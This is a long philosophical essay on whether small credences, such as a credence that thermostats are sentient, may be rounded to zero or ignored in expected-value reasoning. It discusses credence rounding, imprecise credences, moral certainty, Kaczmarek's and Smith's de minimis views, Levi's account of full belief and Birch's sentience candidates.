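The strict atheist needs a zero credence more than the householder does, because any positive real credence in God, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value. A credence of 10⁻¹⁵ in thermostat sentience, by contrast, is low enough to keep 10¹² devices from swamping the calculation. But the atheist can also reply, as Hájek does, that if betting on God has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads, because half of infinity is still infinite. The wager therefore gives no one a reason to prefer betting on God outright. The householder can't make the same objection to the swamping calculation, because its stakes are finite and a coin toss would halve the expected value of helping the thermostats.

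Hájek considers two ways to defend an atheist's zero credence in God. One is to argue that reason alone shows there is no God, for example because nothing could be all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good at once. If the atheist has checked a sound proof of this, even Lindley would let her use 0. The corresponding case against thermostats is Wittgenstein's, which depends on a disputed claim about the word "pain" rather than on a derivable contradiction.

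The atheist may also say that rationality requires only coherence, and that a credence of 0 in God is coherent as long as she gives 1 to there being no God. The householder can say the same about thermostats, and the probability axioms allow it. But they also allow a credence of 1 that thermostats are in agony. If rationality requires only coherence, someone with that credence is as rational as the householder.

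## May a tiny credence be rounded to zero?

Someone who no longer claims to be certain that thermostats aren't sentient may still think that a credence of 10⁻¹² in their sentience is too small to bother with. In credence rounding, she admits that her credence is above 0 but uses 0 whenever she calculates. She has to show only that using 0 does no harm, not that thermostats couldn't feel anything or that she knows they don't.

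### Why people round

Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, imagines someone working out how likely it is to rain during a tennis match. He has forgotten where the match is, and gives 0.48 to New York, 0.48 to Boston and 0.04 to Los Angeles. The chance of rain is 0.7 in New York, 0.9 in Boston and 0.1 in Los Angeles. The full calculation gives

(0.48 × 0.7) + (0.48 × 0.9) + (0.04 × 0.1) = 0.772.

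If he ignores Los Angeles and treats the other two cities as equally likely, he only has to average 0.7 and 0.9, which gives 0.8. That is slightly wrong but close enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Many philosophers think people have outright beliefs as well as credences because beliefs simplify reasoning in this way. Believing that the match is in New York or Boston lets him ignore Los Angeles.

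Real problems have far more possibilities than this. *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) describes Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. One train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2 but has a 50% chance of not stopping, in which case he would owe a $5 fine. His expected costs are $3 and $4.50, so he takes the $3 train. If he included a one-in-10,000 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him buy another, the expected costs would be $3.0003 and $4.5002, and he would make the same choice. He could also allow for muggings and unannounced fare rises, but he couldn't work through every possibility before the shop closed.

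He also can't first work out which possibilities are worth considering, because he would have to either consider all of them or use another shortcut that he hadn't checked. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must ignore some possibilities automatically.

### Does the credence itself become zero?

On Ross and Schroeder's account, believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in one's reasoning, though high stakes can override this disposition. A householder who believes that thermostats feel nothing ignores the possibility that they do when she sets the heating. Her credence that they feel something may still be 10⁻⁶ rather than 0, because belief and credence are separate states with different roles.

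Staffel also holds that the person reasons as if her credence were 0 in a particular situation, and can go back to the higher figure if a mistake would have serious consequences. Ralph Wedgwood, whose view Staffel reports, distinguishes theoretical credences, which depend only on the evidence, from practical credences, which are simplified copies for use in decisions. The householder's practical credence in thermostat sentience could be 0 while her theoretical credence was 10⁻⁶.

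Clarke (2013) goes further in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, arguing that outright belief is a credence of 1 and that credences depend partly on which possibilities a person takes seriously at the time. Greco holds a similar view. On this account, the householder's credence in thermostat sentience really is 0 while she sets the heating. One advantage is that if her credences obey the probability axioms, her beliefs can't contradict one another. The zero is also less rigid than a dogmatic prior, since her credence can rise above 0 without new evidence when she takes the possibility seriously.

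This dependence on context makes the view of little use against the swamping calculation. Anyone who asks how much 10¹² possibly sentient devices should count is already taking their sentience seriously, so her credence is no longer 0. She could refuse to consider the question, but then she has no answer to someone who does consider it. Keefe (2025), in *Belief, certainty and vagueness*, argues that such dependence on context isn't viable anyway.

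There is also a question about what happens to her other credences. Conditionalizing on the possibilities she still considers would keep everything consistent, but Staffel argues that this is too much work for human minds. Computer scientists have shown that probabilistic inference of this kind is, in general, among the hard problems for which no efficient method is known. A shortcut that requires it resembles a cookery video she mentions, which recommends flattening peanut butter between sheets of parchment, freezing it overnight and cutting it into squares to make sandwich-making easier. (*How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* replies with a version of the procedure that is easier to carry out.)

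If people round one credence without adjusting the others, their credences no longer add up. In one of Staffel's examples, someone gives A a credence of 0.96, made up of 0.86 for A with B and 0.1 for A without B. If she rounds A up to 1 and changes nothing else, the two ways for A to be true still total only 0.96. The problem is slight for thermostat sentience, because rounding a credence of 10⁻⁶ down to zero leaves the total only a millionth short of 1, and hardly anyone's credences are that exact.

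### How large the error can be

The householder's zero matters more when she multiplies it. Suppose she rounds every credence below r to 0. Her considered credence in thermostat sentience might be anything up to r, so the expected stake that she leaves out can be almost as large as

r × N × w,

where N is again the number of devices and w is the size of each one's stake compared with a human's. If r is 10⁻⁶, N is 10¹² and w is 10⁻³, the error can reach 1,000 human stakes.

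| Devices affected | Largest error if r is 10⁻⁶ | Value of r that limits the error to one human stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ human stakes | any |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 human stakes | 10⁻³ |
| 10¹² | 1,000 human stakes | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ human stakes | 10⁻²¹ |

The last column is the break-even credence, 1/(N × w). More generally, rounding is safe if the error is too small to change which option comes out best. Suppose one option leads another by D human stakes when she leaves the devices out. She can safely round if r × N × w is less than D, or in other words if

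r < D/(N × w).

When the lead is 10 human stakes and there are 10¹² devices, r must be below 10⁻⁸. Renzo's ticket scanner easily passes the same kind of test, because it changes each train's expected cost by a fraction of a cent and those costs differ by $1.50.

She doesn't need an exact credence to apply this test. If she has good grounds for thinking that her credence should be below 10⁻¹⁵, rounding it to zero produces an error of at most a millionth of a human stake across 10¹² devices, and she can stop calculating. But rounding can't supply the grounds for a credence that low. If she has grounds only for thinking that it should be below 10⁻⁶, she can round when she adjusts her own heating but not when she sets policy for every device in the world.

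It also matters whether one rounds before or after multiplying. A builder who rounds the price of a 0.4p washer to 0p before multiplying will calculate that a million washers cost nothing, when they cost £4,000. The householder should likewise multiply first and round afterwards, which means keeping the credence she wanted to discard.

The errors from rounding can also add up across small decisions. If a million people each make a decision that affects a different million devices, each person can round a credence of up to 10⁻⁶ to zero and be wrong by no more than a thousandth of a human stake, but their combined error may be as much as 1,000 human stakes.

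### Should the stakes reopen the question?

In a pair of cases from Ross and Schroeder, Hannah has put three sandwiches in the fridge and told Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. When a friend without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands it over. When her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him tuna because the sandwich on the right might be the peanut butter one. Her evidence is the same both times, but a mistake could seriously harm her nephew, so it would be reckless of her to go on ignoring the possibility of one.

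A defender of rounding has to explain why 10¹² devices shouldn't have the same effect as the nephew. She can rightly say that stakes are not evidence and so shouldn't change her credence in thermostat sentience. But she rounded that credence to 0 because doing so saved effort and risked little, and she loses that reason if the risk grows.

She might also object that the nephew is real, whereas the devices have nothing at stake unless they are sentient. But the nephew will die only if Sarah is wrong about the sandwich, just as the devices will be harmed only if she is wrong about their sentience. The nephew's allergy is certain, while nobody knows how much a sentient thermostat would have at stake. That is a reason to use a low w, which the calculation already allows for.

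A better defence appeals to general rules. Ross and Schroeder suggest that beliefs are rational if they come from procedures that strike the best balance between saving effort and reaching good decisions. A rule of ignoring the feelings of lifeless objects saves a great deal of effort, and perhaps people should follow it even in the rare case where it goes wrong, just as they should keep a promise that has become inconvenient. But to show that the rule strikes the best balance, its defender has to estimate the harm it does, including the expected harm to 10¹² devices. If she uses a credence of 0, she assumes what she is trying to prove. If she uses 10⁻⁶, the expected harm may be 1,000 human stakes, and she has to show that the effort saved outweighs it.

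She could instead adopt a rule of ignoring small probabilities whatever the stakes, but that would be a rule for making decisions and would not change her credence.

### Ten thousand possibilities that each round to zero

Suppose someone rounds every credence below 10⁻⁴. She considers 10,000 incompatible laws that might connect matter with experience, each of which would make thermostats sentient, and gives each a credence of 10⁻⁵. Together they have a credence of

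10,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1.

The total is 0 if she rounds before adding and 10% if she adds before rounding. At 10%, the expected stake of 10¹² devices is 100 million human stakes. Her answer depends on how finely she divides the possibilities. She could divide the remaining 90% into 90,000 laws on which thermostats feel nothing, also at 10⁻⁵ each. Every law would then round to 0, so she would have ruled out every possibility.

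The philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to illustrate a similar difficulty with outright belief. If a credence above 0.999999 is enough for belief, then in a fair lottery with two million tickets, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win.

Hannes Leitgeb's repair is to require beliefs to be stable. A person may believe A only if her credence in A would stay above one half on learning anything that is consistent with A and has a positive probability. If her credence in thermostat sentience is 10⁻⁶ and she considers nothing else, her belief that thermostats feel nothing passes. Collins (2018), in *Simple belief*, objects that she can lose such a belief merely by considering more possibilities, such as the results of a series of coin tosses. Twenty tosses are enough here. The chance that all of them land heads is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose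 she were to learn that either thermostats are sentient or all 20 tosses landed heads. Her credence that thermostats feel nothing would fall to about

9.5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.49.

The belief is therefore no longer stable, even though coins have nothing to do with thermostats. Leitgeb acknowledges that stability depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Collins thinks this dependence is a more serious problem than Leitgeb allows.

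A simpler remedy is to round only the credence in the claim that matters to the decision. For the householder deciding about thermostats, that is the claim that they are sentient, not any particular law that would make them so. This avoids rounding each of the 10,000 laws to zero, but she must first add up her credences in them, and people do that badly. In experiments Staffel describes, people who judge the parts of a possibility separately give them a higher total probability than they give the whole possibility. Someone may think she is more likely to buy a Volkswagen, a Porsche or one of several other makes than to buy a car. The householder might say "zero" when asked about thermostat sentience in general, but allow a small chance for each theory that implies it.

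### When an ignored theory turns out to matter

Rounding can also distort what a person learns from evidence. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) criticises historians and philosophers of science who assume they can safely leave out other theories when the ones they know about have nearly all the probability.

Their main example is an urn containing 10¹⁵ balls, with one theory about its contents for each letter of the alphabet. Under theory A, every ball is marked "A" except one, which is marked "Z". Theory B is the same but with "B" in place of "A", and so on up to theory Y. Under theory Z, every ball is marked "Z". Theory A starts with a probability of about one half, B with about one quarter, and so on, which leaves theory Z with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Someone content with an accuracy of one in a million leaves out theories X, Y and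 Z.

She then draws a ball marked "Z". All the theories she kept gave this a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so the draw doesn't favour any of them, and her credence in theory A stays at about one half. If she had kept theory Z, her credence in A would have fallen to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and she would have been almost certain of Z.

The probability she left out was tiny compared with 1 but far larger than the probability that the other theories gave to the draw. Only the second comparison matters when she divides by the total probability of the evidence. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a person can ignore very improbable theories if at least one theory she keeps makes the evidence reasonably likely, or if no theory she ignores does.

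Everyday evidence about thermostats meets the first condition, because if they feel nothing, they will very likely click on and off and show no sign of discomfort. The imagined experiment in which people link their brains to a thermostat and feel a faint discomfort might meet neither condition. Suppose the result is certain if thermostats are sentient and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ if they aren't. Someone with a credence of 10⁻⁶ in sentience should then raise it to about 99%, while someone who has rounded it to 0 will stay at 0.

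If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the link itself creates the discomfort, the proper credence afterwards is only about 1%. Rounding to 0 is then a much smaller error in belief, but with 10¹² devices it still leaves out an expected 10 million human stakes.

People who round can avoid this by keeping the original figure, or at least being able to work it out again when something surprising happens. That is the chief advantage of rounding over a dogmatic prior of 0. It also means the zero can't be their whole view of thermostats. Collins gives a case where someone needs the original figures at once. God telephones to say that either your lottery ticket has won or you are a brain in a vat. If you thought the vat was nine times as likely as the win, your credence in having won should now be 0.1. If you had rounded both to 0 and forgotten the figures, you wouldn't know which to expect.

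### Zero, one and "epsilon"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, proposes that 0 and 1 aren't probabilities, just as infinity isn't an integer, so he would not allow a tiny credence to be rounded to zero. He rewrites probabilities as odds, and odds as logarithms measured in decibels. On this scale, even odds are 0, a probability of 10⁻⁶ is about −60, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ is about −150. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴ adds 40 decibels wherever one starts, so the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. A probability of 0 would be at minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. Yudkowsky applies his proposal even to logical truths, for which Lindley would allow a probability of 1.

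The change of scale doesn't prove this by itself, because anyone can add the two infinities to the ends of the logarithmic scale, as mathematicians often do with the real numbers. The claim that certainty requires infinite evidence is the learning argument again. But the two scales show why people disagree about rounding. Rounding 10⁻⁶ to 0 moves a credence by one millionth on the ordinary scale and by an infinite distance on the logarithmic scale. The first distance, multiplied by N × w, is the error in an expected stake, and the second is the amount of evidence it would take to undo the change.

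Several readers replied that mathematics needs 0 and 1. One noted that the probabilities of "A and B", "A without B", "B without A" and "neither" add up to 1, and asked whether that 1 wasn't a probability. Another sketched a theory without certainty and found that conditional probabilities were no longer well defined, so Bayes's theorem stopped working, though he suggested a repair. A third compared 0 and 1 to the massless rods of school physics, which don't exist but make the calculations easier. The comparison describes rounding fairly, though engineers stop treating a rod as massless when its weight starts to matter.

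One reader argued that there was no point in marking a region of one's map "maybe this map doesn't make any sense at all", since one would have to ignore it anyway. Yudkowsky answered that his own map had such a region. It doesn't affect his everyday decisions because it is no use in making them, but it stays on the map. He said that whether to ignore something is a matter for decision theory, and that "probability theory should usually be firewalled off from preferences". On this view, the householder may ignore thermostats when she acts but should not assign zero credence to their sentience.

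Many people who accept Yudkowsky's argument now say "epsilon" instead of "zero". They mean a very small positive number that they haven't worked out, not an infinitesimal. Critics suspect that this is a way of sounding like a careful Bayesian without doing the work, because people who say it often can't name any evidence that would raise their credence to 5%. Defenders reply that working out the number isn't worth the time. Some use "epsilon" for any probability lower than the chance that they have gone mad.

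Rounding a tiny credence to zero is defensible for a single thermostat. For 10¹² of them, whether they outweigh a person depends on whether "epsilon" means 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁵, so the credence is worth estimating. A rough method is to count how many independent one-in-ten coincidences it would take to make the claim a serious possibility. Six coincidences correspond to a credence of about 10⁻⁶, and fifteen to about 10⁻¹⁵. Few people could say confidently which figure is closer for thermostats.

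### A range instead of a number

Someone in that position might do better to give a range, such as 0 to 10⁻⁶, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. A range avoids false precision, but it doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose she can protect 10¹² devices by giving up 10 human stakes. If she does nothing, the expected loss is between 0 and 1,000 human stakes, depending on the credence used. Protecting the devices is better only for credences above 10⁻⁸.

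| Decision rule | Comparison of costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the best worst case | 10 against 1,000 | Protect |
| Choose the option with the best best case | 10 against 0 | Do nothing |
| Use the middle of the range | 10 against 500 | Protect |
| Allow any option that is best for some credence in the range | Each is best somewhere | Either |
| Keep to the present policy unless another is better throughout the range | Neither is better throughout | Do nothing, if that is the present policy |

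So including 0 in the range doesn't protect her from swamping. Two of the rules favour the devices because of the upper end of the range, and the last would keep any protection she already had.

If the upper end of her range were 10⁻⁹, the expected loss from doing nothing would be at most one human stake, compared with 10 from protecting the devices, so every rule would recommend doing nothing. The last rule would recommend it whatever the present policy was, because doing nothing would be better throughout the range. But she would need a reason to set the upper end at 10⁻⁹ rather than 10⁻⁶, and she gave a range to avoid making that choice.

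Someone whose credence is a range reaching down to 0 also learns badly from evidence. The usual way to update the range is to conditionalize every credence in it separately. After two independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10⁴ each, the upper end rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 99%, while the lower end stays at 0. Removing the 0 satisfies regularity but hardly helps, because the range still contains positive credences so small that the findings leave them close to 0. If the range starts at 10⁻¹⁵ instead, four such findings raise the lower end to about 91%. To learn from the evidence, she therefore has to choose the smallest credence she is willing to take seriously, and regularity doesn't determine what it should be.

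## Can we take it for granted without a credence of zero?

Someone who can't settle on a small credence that thermostats are sentient might stop looking for a figure and take it for granted that they feel nothing, much as she plans next week without allowing for the chance that she will die before then. She has practical certainty that thermostats aren't sentient, but her credence that they are is still above 0.

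This idea used to be called moral certainty. Jacob Bernoulli, in a book published in 1713, called something morally certain if its probability was so close to complete certainty that the difference could not be noticed. He suggested a standard of 99/100 or 999/1,000 and wanted magistrates to fix one. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon based his standard on mortality tables. A healthy man of 56 had about one chance in 10,000 of dying within a day and did not worry about it, so Buffon treated any smaller probability as zero. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, gives later thresholds of 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet and 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel. Borel meant 10⁻⁶ for one person's affairs and used 10⁻¹⁵ for events on the scale of the whole Earth.

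The person who divided her credence among three theories of consciousness ended up with a credence of 0.000109 in thermostat sentience. By Buffon's standard she would have to take thermostats into account, but at 0.00009 she could have ignored any number of them. Under a numerical threshold, moral certainty depends only on how small a probability is, whatever it is a probability of. But most people who dismiss thermostat sentience have never assigned it a probability, so they presumably have some other reason.

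An expected-value calculation includes every outcome with a positive credence. If someone keeps her credence in thermostat sentience above 0 but leaves thermostats out of a decision that affects them, she is no longer doing that calculation. An account of practical certainty that permits this must therefore change either her credence or her way of deciding, even if it is framed as a view about belief or evidence.

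### A magic spell and a snowy morning

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for Kaczmarek's pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, and thinks they are about equally unlikely to save anyone. He would refuse the mugger's offer and accept the warlord's, and he expects many people to agree. Since the probabilities are about equal, a threshold below which small probabilities are ignored can't explain both choices.

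In his view, the offers differ in how much of one's understanding of the world would have to change. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin is improbable, but nobody would need to think differently about coins. If invisible goblins, rather than gravity, pulled things to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but people would be fundamentally wrong about the laws of nature. Kaczmarek defines a possibility's "presumed distance" as how much someone's model of the world would have to change if that possibility were true. He first proposes that an agent may ignore any possibility whose presumed distance is great enough.

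He abandons it because people are often unsure which model is right. They could average the distances, weighting each by their credence in the model, but this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone has equal credence in string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories in physics, and has built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true. The disaster has a distance of 1 on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity, so its average distance is 50.5. If that is far enough to ignore, she may switch on the device even though she thinks it has an even chance of destroying the world.

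Kaczmarek's other example has three models, three possible events and a cut-off of 100.

| | Distance on model 1 (credence 0.49) | Distance on model 2 (credence 0.49) | Distance on model 3 (credence 0.02) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event 3 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

Events 1 and 3 lie beyond the cut-off, so the agent may ignore them and bet everything on event 2. But the agent's credence in the only model that supports event 2 is 0.02. Someone unsure which theory of consciousness is right could easily be in this position, since experience in a two-part sensor is unremarkable if integrated information theory is true but far-fetched if biological naturalism is.

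Kaczmarek's final version, which brings probability back in, allows an agent to ignore outlandish outcomes. An outcome is outlandish if it happens only in models that together have a tiny share of her credence, and that she might have given none at all if practical rationality had not seemed to demand it. Rescue by magic is outlandish, whereas snow in Los Angeles is merely rare, because it can happen in the models she believes. The mugger therefore gains nothing by promising more, and likewise, if thermostat sentience is outlandish, it remains so however many thermostats there are.

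Whether thermostat sentience is outlandish depends on what counts as a model. If integrated information theory is one model and Chalmers's unrestricted law is another, the person in the earlier example gives a credence of 0.1 to models on which a thermostat might feel something. That is not tiny, so for her thermostat sentience is like snow in Los Angeles, a possibility she must take into account.

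But Kaczmarek says he thinks of models as exceptionless hypotheses about how the world is arranged. A model that complete would include the laws connecting matter with experience, so although it could leave snow to chance, it would settle whether thermostats of a given design feel anything. Integrated information theory would then divide into versions on which they do and versions on which they don't. Her total credence in the models with sentient thermostats would be her credence in thermostat sentience, 0.000109. For thermostats, then, the relevant models have a tiny share of her credence exactly when her credence in their sentience is tiny, and Kaczmarek's principle again becomes very similar to Buffon's.

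The clause about models she might not otherwise have believed at all remains distinctive. One person may concede a credence of 10⁻⁶ only because a philosopher has told her about regularity. Another may reach the same figure by thinking about Chalmers's series of fish, slugs and thermostats. The clause fits the first person much better, although regularity is not strictly a demand of practical rationality.

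Kaczmarek permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but does not require it, and he points out that this has an awkward result. Suppose an engineer can spare ten thermostats a possible bad feeling, or spare twenty at the same cost. She may ignore the possible feelings of the twenty but count those of the ten, and so choose to spare only ten, which makes no sense if she is going to help thermostats at all. Requiring people to ignore such outcomes would solve this, but then anyone who spent a penny on a thermostat's feelings would be irrational.

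### What would need a special explanation

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, relies on a notion of normality in which an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, given the person's evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be an explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. Losing at poker with three of a kind is bad luck and needs no special explanation.

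He illustrates the difference with two ways of getting painkillers for a friend's headache. Many people would drive to the pharmacy, although they know that the drive could end in a fatal accident. They would not enter an innocent person in a "death lottery", in which she dies if someone draws the one marked ticket, even if the lottery had so many blank tickets that it was less likely to kill anyone than the drive. A fatal accident would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, whereas drawing the marked ticket is as normal a result as drawing any other.

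Smith gives every possibility a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. A disjunction is only as abnormal as its less abnormal part, while the degrees in a conjunction add up:

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

ab(X and Y) = ab(Y) + ab(X given Y).

The agent chooses a threshold and ignores every outcome whose degree of abnormality exceeds it. She then calculates expected utility from the remaining outcomes, using their probabilities conditional on none of the ignored outcomes occurring. In a fair lottery, she can never ignore the possibility that a particular ticket wins. Some ticket must win, so "one of them wins" has degree 0. If the tickets are all equally normal, it follows from the rule for disjunctions that each ticket's winning also has degree 0.

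If one thermostat felt the cold and others of the same design did not, that would need explaining. But if Chalmers's unrestricted law is true, every thermostat has always had experiences, and nothing unusual has happened to any of them. The earlier example of a threshold for experience on a scale of organisation raises the same difficulty. If no position for the threshold needs more explanation than another, the positions are like lottery tickets. Given that there is a threshold, each position has degree 0, including those low enough for a thermostat to have experiences. The agent can't dismiss these low positions as abnormal, even though their combined probability is only 1 in 500.

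Smith's approach gives more help with the step from experience to sentience. Let E again be the claim that a thermostat has experiences, and V the claim that some of them feel good or bad. The abnormality of its being sentient is then

ab(E) + ab(V given E).

Even if E needs no special explanation, one can sensibly ask what would make so simple a device's experience unpleasant. If the answer needs enough explaining, the total explanation required exceeds the threshold, and one may ignore thermostat sentience. This is probably the best case Smith's approach offers for setting thermostats aside, and it doesn't depend on a small probability. It won't persuade someone who thinks that feeling bad just is being in a state that one's system works to end, because on that view the unpleasantness needs no further explanation.

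The evidence against thermostat sentience is less helpful than it looks. Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson objected that Smith's theory would let people ignore dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, because building materials rarely give off so much. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that a low average doesn't mean a high level in one sample would need explaining. It would need explaining if someone had tested the sample and found it safe, but nobody has a comparable test for feeling in thermostats.

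Smith's Lyme disease example is more favourable to the householder. Smith thinks that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of having the disease when booking a trip, even though its early stages may produce no symptoms. A thermostat might likewise feel something without showing it. But doctors know how people catch Lyme disease, so they can say what must have happened if this person has it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a device would come to feel.

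The rule for disjunctions avoids the trouble that rounding has with 10,000 laws of 10⁻⁵ each. If every law has degree 3 and the threshold is 2, their disjunction also has degree 3, and the agent may ignore them all together. But their combined credence is 0.1, which is a great deal to ignore. Smith describes a similar problem with a damaged roof on 20 supports, where the roof will fall if any support fails. Engineers have tested each support, so each failure would be abnormal, and by the rule for disjunctions so would the collapse. Yet if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is

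1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Smith leaves this problem open. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have since objected that risks "add up". In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026), Smith argues that reinterpreting the theory partly avoids their criticisms.

Smith's view, like Kaczmarek's, is permissive. An agent may drop abnormal outcomes or keep them, so someone who gives up 10 human stakes to protect 10¹² thermostats has not necessarily made a mistake. In reply to another of Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections, Smith suggests that an agent who drops abnormal outcomes could break ties using ordinary expected utility, much as the engineer with the disconnected boiler might use dominance.

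### A closed question that can be reopened

Kaczmarek and Smith change the calculation but not the credence, while the American philosopher Isaac Levi does the reverse. He starts from everything a person is certain of, which he calls her state of full belief. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (2007), he defines a claim as seriously possible for her if it is consistent with her full beliefs. Her credence in anything those beliefs entail must be 1.

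So if the householder fully believes that thermostats feel nothing, her credence in their sentience is 0. She needs no new decision rule, because the devices contribute nothing when she multiplies probabilities by stakes as usual. But this is not practical certainty in the sense defined earlier, because she no longer admits that her credence in their lack of sentience is below 1.

Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* traces this view to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that the mere logical possibility of error is no reason to doubt something. Real doubt, unlike the "paper" doubt produced by putting a question mark after a sentence, needs a positive reason and usually begins with a surprise. According to Levi, a person need not justify her present full beliefs to herself, though she may have to justify them to others, and she should be able to justify changing them. The philosopher Bengt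 Hansson notes that Levi allows certainty well beyond logic, mathematics and other a priori truths, whereas Lindley and Tang would not allow the householder such certainty.

A credence of zero is easier to revise on Levi's account than under a dogmatic prior, because he separates being certain from being unable to change one's mind. The householder can be sure that thermostats feel nothing and still accept that she may one day give up that belief, by removing it from her full beliefs rather than by conditionalizing. In *Degrees of Belief*, Levi (2005) gives each person a "confirmational commitment", a rule that specifies the credences she should have in each possible state of full belief. Her rule might specify 0 for thermostat sentience now and 10⁻⁶ if she stops being certain. From that nonzero credence, she could update on evidence by conditionalizing.

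This is close to Williamson's method of recalculating from an initial distribution. But Levi also lets the agent revise the rule, and her credence of zero depends on what she fully believes, whether or not those beliefs amount to knowledge.

It is harder to say when she should reopen the question. Olsson explains that a person may give up a belief to make room for a more comprehensive and informative theory. A person might also give one up to inquire with an opponent without begging the question. The householder and Chalmers, for example, could assume only what they both accept, which doesn't include the insentience of thermostats. Levi wants this option to be available, but doesn't claim that anyone must take it.

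Olsson illustrates the danger of certainty with the invasion of Iraq. He writes that George W. Bush and his associates were presumably certain beforehand that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, so they saw no reason to let the inspectors continue. They later changed their minds. A householder who feels no doubt that thermostats lack sentience has equally little reason to support research on the question. If she really is certain, she should also accept Williamson's bet of a penny against torture.

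Levi also distinguishes whether a possibility is serious from whether it is relevant to the choice at hand. Someone can ignore an irrelevant possibility without being certain that it is false. In his example, someone is offered a bet that the parties will cancel if a certain claim is false. If they cancel it, she receives the same whether or not she accepted, so she can ignore that possibility when she decides. Thermostat sentience is irrelevant to most decisions in the same way. A person choosing an umbrella could think it 50% likely that thermostats suffer and still ignore that possibility, because the choice doesn't affect thermostats. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility in a decision that affects 10¹² devices.

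### Evidence of a realistic possibility

Birch counts a system as a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and the evidence is rich enough to guide precautions. He uses this standard to decide which systems' possible feelings we should consider. He holds that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that he also has a lower category, "investigation priorities", which includes spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms but not plants.

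A household thermostat would presumably fail both conditions for candidacy. Birch describes the view that plants and bacteria are sentient as speculation, outside the "zone of reasonable disagreement" that policy-makers need to consider, and a view that included thermostats would be even further outside it. The thermostat would also fail the second condition, because nobody could design a precaution without knowing which of its states would feel bad. But failing that condition is little evidence of whether the device feels anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that an omnipotent God would fail it too, since people have no idea what would put God's welfare at risk.

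A bare computer chip is no more a candidate for sentience than the thermostat. But Birch counts AI systems as candidates if they have the computational markers of sentience according to theories such as global workspace theory. So the same chip could be part of a candidate while running one program but not while running another.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that the line between speculation and credible evidence is unclear. Some scientists interpret findings about plants and bacteria as evidence of sentience. Birch dismisses this interpretation as speculative, but he relies on theories that place consciousness in the midbrain, or in a comparable structure in insects called the central complex. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why these theories are not speculative too, since a more popular group of theories emphasises connections among neural elements rather than a particular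 region.

Birch concedes in the book that his treatment of insects is a "judgment call" on which other expert panels could easily differ, but denies that it is arbitrary. That is a fair answer for borderline cases, and doubts about how to classify insect larvae do not make thermostats any more borderline. It is a weaker reason for excluding whole theories. Integrated information theory allows experience in some very simple devices, and the scientists who defend it offer arguments and experiments. A policy-maker who calls its implications for thermostats speculative needs to say what those arguments lack.

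The behavioural evidence has a related weakness. Birch gives most weight to signs that an animal represents risks and opportunities and weighs them against each other, as when a hermit crab puts up with a stronger electric shock to keep a better shell. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, apparently without consciousness. A smart thermostat that balances warmth against the price of electricity does something similar, though a simple thermostat with a bending coil does not. Birch treats no single argument as decisive, so he need not accept the smart thermostat as a candidate for sentience, but the example shows how much depends on judgement.

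As a possible repair, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest counting a species as a candidate only if more than 20% of academics in relevant fields have a credence above 20% in its sentience. If the standard covered devices too, thermostats would probably fail it, since only a small minority of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured consciousness in particles or plants. The line would be clearer, but it would depend on who counted as an expert and might change with academic fashion.

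Birch has a practical reason to exclude some theories from discussion. He wants citizens' panels to decide what is proportionate, and there are "too many possible-but-very-low-probability theories" for a panel to discuss them all without being derailed. This is a good reason to keep thermostats off a panel's agenda, but not a reason for its members to lower their credence that thermostats are sentient.

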